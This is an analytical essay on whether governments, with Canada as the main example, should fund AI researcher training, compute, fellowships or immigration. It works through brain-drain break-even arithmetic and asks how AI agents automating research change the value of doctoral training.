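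Many firms do pay for general training, including the German companies that take on apprentices. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained why in *Beyond Becker* (1999). If rivals can't easily judge the programmer's new skills, they may offer only $170,000. The bank can match that and keep the other $30,000 a year of the programmer's value, which pays for the training in a little over three years. But if the programmer leaves after one year, the next employer gets the $30,000 a year without having paid for the training. Because of this risk, the bank trains fewer people than would be worthwhile for employers as a whole. Norwegian manufacturers seem to have benefited in the same way when they hired workers from multinationals, because these workers added much more to productivity than to the wage bill.

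Becker's version probably fits the best-known AI researchers, because labs compete fiercely for them and can judge their work from their papers. A student who hopes to earn £630,000 at Anthropic needs little extra incentive from the government to train. A shortage of supervisors and chips is more likely to limit such students' training.

The argument for public money is stronger for people who apply AI in hospitals and ministries, because most of the benefit goes to patients and taxpayers. ISED's strategy gives the example of Ross Mitchell, a researcher at Amii, the national AI institute in Edmonton. Mitchell created Jenkins, a free program that writes doctors' notes. Hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta use it, and the strategy claims that it lets them see up to 20% more patients per shift. Even at half that figure, Mitchell's salary is a very small fraction of the program's value.

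### A country that expects its graduates to leave

Governments face a version of the bank's problem when their graduates can emigrate. Suppose it costs $300,000 to train a researcher, who then produces a benefit of $1 million ten years later. At an interest rate of 5%, that benefit is worth about $614,000 today:

$1,000,000 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $614,000

The world gains $314,000. But if the country expects to capture only 45% of the benefit, because the researcher may leave, its share is worth $276,000, so it declines to pay for the training. At 55%, its share is worth $338,000, so it pays. The break-even point is just under 49%.

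The country's share depends on how many graduates stay, how many of the others return, and how much of their value is left when they do. Let *r* be the chance that a graduate stays, *b* the chance that one who leaves comes back, and *k* the fraction of the benefit that a returnee still brings. The share is then

*r* + (1 − *r*)*bk*

| Stay (*r*) | Leavers who return (*b*) | Benefit left on return (*k*) | Country's share | Worth today | Decision |
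|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | None | – | 45% | $276,000 | Decline |
| 55% | None | – | 55% | $338,000 | Invest |
| 40% | 27% | All | 56% | $345,000 | Invest |
| 40% | 27% | Half | 48% | $295,000 | Decline |
| 40% | 38% | Half | 51% | $316,000 | Invest |

Researchers found the 27% return rate among Indian scientists and the 38% rate among skilled migrants in general. If 40% of graduates stayed, a country that ignored return would never invest, but one that expected some of the others back might, provided they came home while their knowledge was still useful.

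This fear may apply to few countries. In the Carnegie count, even Europe kept 60% of the researchers it educated, well above the break-even point. However, a country can keep a researcher and still lose much of the benefit. American companies and universities account for about half of the patent citations to foreign science, so a researcher in Portugal may help American firms more than Portuguese ones.

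The example also leaves out anything students contribute while they train. The country that captures 45% falls short by only about $24,000, and it would break even if the student did an extra $5,500 worth of teaching or research at home in each of five years. Most doctoral students surely do that much. Emigration alone should therefore not deter a country that can keep nearly half its graduates, although one that keeps a fifth has good reason to worry.

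When a country declines to fund training, a deal with the destination country could make the investment worthwhile. If the destination receives the other 55% of the benefit, worth $338,000, it could contribute $30,000 towards the training and both countries would gain. They could arrange this through joint scholarships, or the home country could offer student loans that it cancels after graduates have worked there for some years, though a large debt might also discourage people from returning.

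### Elections and announcements

A minister who funds a doctoral programme in 2027 will see few graduates before 2031, and most of the benefit will come later still. In the example, the country with a 55% share earns about 6.2% a year on its investment. A government that expected to lose office might refuse to invest because it wanted a quicker or larger return, even though the world as a whole would earn nearly 13%.

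A data centre gives a minister something to show voters sooner than investment in researchers does. Canada's November 2026 budget proposed financial support for 500 megawatts of computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). Voters can picture that number, and a minister can visit the building site. A research community is harder to show the public because it consists largely of people who know one another and have worked together for years.

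Still, politicians can make talent visible when they want to. Canada named its new research chairs after Eddie Goldenberg, a former senior adviser to Prime Minister Jean Chrétien, and four members of the government announced the first results in Vancouver. Famous recruits are easy to celebrate, so if elections distort spending on talent, they probably do so mainly by favouring these recruits over teachers, technicians and people who can write a good contract. One of Canada's larger chairs costs C$8 million over eight years, enough to pay for 66 of the same programme's doctoral scholarships at C$120,000 each.

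Governments also have less reason to build data centres themselves when private investors are willing to fund them. Simon Ahdoot, who runs the Canadian data-centre company Hypertec, told The Logic before the 2025 budget that the government should not fund new centres directly, saying "There's a lot of money out there to put into AI." He did want the state to guarantee loans. Investors can own a data centre and rent it out, but they cannot own an engineer, so public money spent on training is less likely to replace private money that would have come anyway.

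### Public pay and immigration

Governments also find it hard to hire the people they need for their own work. Osborne (2026) reports in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* that Canada's 2026 budget sets aside C$1 billion for government technology projects and C$21.8 million, about 2% as much, for fellowships to bring in experts. If each fellow costs C$200,000 a year, the fellowship money will pay for about 27 fellows for four years.

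This comparison is more worrying than the one between researchers and supercomputers. According to the industry department's strategy, fellows will help the government buy, evaluate and deploy AI, and whether the C$1 billion is well spent depends on that work. Canada will presumably also use existing staff, but Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, notes that the public service is on course to shrink by 10% by 2029. Ministers will struggle to defend high salaries for a few AI specialists while cutting other public servants' jobs. Fellowships avoid part of this problem because they are outside the normal pay scales, but fellows usually leave after a few years and take what they have learned with them.

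Immigration politics limits recruitment from abroad in a similar way. Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing for parliament's immigration committee, stresses that the country will recruit researchers within its existing immigration targets. A thousand researchers are too few to affect those totals much. Foreign students are numerous enough to affect them, and the budget that promised to recruit researchers also cut student numbers, as Deccan Chronicle's *Canada to Poach H-1B Visa Holders, International Researchers* reports. Some of the students Canada turns away would have become the kind of researchers it later pays millions to attract. Ministers may know this and still conclude that voters care more about the total number of immigrants.

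### The case against spending more

Extra money may raise salaries without producing many more researchers. Training a researcher takes years, and in the meantime governments and companies bid for the same people. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that a large part of US federal research spending went into higher pay. In AI, such bidding could become very expensive. Leicht's plan for a frontier project allows about $40 billion over four years for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million per person per year. Most of this is for matching the labs' pay, and Leicht adds at least $10 billion more to compensate recruits for the shares they would give up.

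This is a strong argument against competing for people who already work at frontier labs. It applies less to training, which increases the number of specialists as long as universities have people to teach them.

A subsidy also wastes money when it goes to people who would have come or stayed anyway. The Government of Canada says its first awards cover people from 13 countries, as well as dozens of Canadians who chose to keep working in Canada. Some of these Canadians may be returning from abroad, which is what the scheme is for, and others may never have planned to leave. As with internships, one test is whether the applicants who narrowly missed out came to Canada anyway. If most did, the awards achieved little.

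Computing power may be scarcer than talent. Canada is the best example because it funded talent unusually early, committing C$125 million to its first AI strategy in 2017 and another C$443 million in 2022. Its researchers had also helped to invent the methods behind today's models. Yet Cohen reports that Canada had about 0.7% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2023, the lowest share in the G7, and that many of its best graduates leave for the United States. According to the government's strategy, nearly 70% of start-ups led by Canadians end up headquartered abroad. Cohen advises several AI companies that would benefit from more public spending, but these figures are hard to dismiss.

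*Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) describes how small Canadian companies were still struggling to get enough computing power by late 2026. Training another fifty doctoral students might then mainly benefit California. Keeping researchers in a country also takes stable university departments. A leading researcher recruited from Stanford will not stay long in a department that is dismissing its junior staff. CAUT, which represents Canadian university teachers, welcomed the protection of some research funding in 2025 but complained of unprecedented job losses.

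Investing in chips without having enough skilled researchers doesn't work well either. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Meta had plenty of compute and data but struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta is only one company, though, and it may have had other problems, such as poor management. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) similarly argues that computing investments and export controls can't make up for the United States' shrinking lead in talent.

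A government can find out fairly cheaply whether it lacks chips or people who know how to use them. If researchers wait months for time on the public supercomputer, the government should buy more chips. If the machine is often idle, or busy with badly designed jobs, the government needs more skilled people. By this test, Canada's choice to spend more on compute after years of spending on researchers looks reasonable, though the same choice would be wrong in a country that has new chips but too few people to run them.

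### If AI does the research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. Agents at OpenAI do about three days of work for every day a typical researcher works. Leicht expects that in 2027 most of the workers at a frontier developer will be AI agents, and people will mainly supply the ideas. The job a student trains for may therefore be gone by the time they finish a doctorate, nine or ten years after starting university in 2026.

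In the investment example, suppose the researcher's skills have a fixed chance of becoming worthless each year. A 1.2% chance is enough to make the country with a 55% share decline to invest, even though the world as a whole still gains until the chance reaches about 7%. Nobody knows the true figure, but 7% now looks low for someone who mainly writes and debugs code.

Shorter training is much safer. A hypothetical course that costs $30,000 and produces a $100,000 benefit after two years has the same ratio of benefit to cost as before. With a 10% chance each year that the skill becomes worthless, the benefit is worth about $73,000 today, and even a country that captures only 45% of it gains slightly more than it spends. At the same risk, the ten-year investment is worth only $214,000 to the whole world, less than its $300,000 cost.

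#### Which skills lose value

The skills most at risk are writing standard code, running experiments and watching for routine faults. The K2 team's monitor already restarts a failed training run by itself. Knowledge of particular tricks also loses value when an agent can find them by trying thousands of variations.

One of the main reasons to recruit people from frontier labs is that they bring their old employer's methods with them. Leicht calls such hiring a form of "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", but expects it to become less effective. Labs are dividing their work so that each person sees less of it, and agents reduce the need for colleagues to explain things to one another. Governments may have only a few years left to gain knowledge this way.

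Other skills should gain value. When an agent can run a hundred experiments overnight, somebody still has to decide which questions are worth the computing power and notice when an impressive result is wrong. Demand should also grow for people who can test whether a model is dangerous, and for doctors or engineers who know their field well enough to catch an agent's mistakes. Managers who can reorganise a hospital around a new tool become more useful as the tools improve. AI may eventually take over some of these tasks too, but a public body will still want a person to be accountable for the decision.

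Pay and hiring in 2026 fit this picture, though they are weak evidence about 2036. The labs were still offering very high salaries in London, and OpenAI's new jobs in Dublin were largely for people who work with customers. Leicht expects agents to do most of the work, but would still spend about $16 billion a year on staff for a frontier project, and initially about $2 billion a year on foreign agents.

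A country that relied on agents instead of people would also depend on the agents' suppliers. Leicht notes that Anthropic has limited the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models. The June cut-off showed that a government can withdraw a model altogether. Open models offer some protection, but a country needs skilled people to run them and to judge what they can safely do.

#### Who will train the beginners

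Automation may make employers even less willing to train people. Young engineers used to learn by doing simple tasks beside experienced colleagues, and the employer got some useful work in return. If an agent does those tasks more cheaply, a firm has to pay to train beginners without getting that work, and a rival can still hire them away. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* warns that the next generation may then fail to learn what its elders know. So AI can reduce the number of experts a country needs and still leave it with too few, because nobody has paid to train them.

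This is the best argument for continuing to fund doctorates. A doctoral student spends years choosing questions, designing experiments and finding out why they failed, with a supervisor who has done it before. That work draws more on the skills that should last than most junior programming does. Students also use agents, and could learn to supervise ten at a time. But a doctorate spent mainly on writing software for a supervisor's project is now hard to justify.

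Governments can reduce the risk by paying in stages. They could fund two years of advanced study, let students leave with a useful qualification, and offer three more years to those whose research still looks worthwhile. If the field changes in 2029, the government has no funding commitment that runs to 2036, and the students who leave can work in hospitals and ministries that are short of such graduates. Joint training in AI and another subject offers similar protection, because a doctor whose AI skills go out of date can still treat patients.
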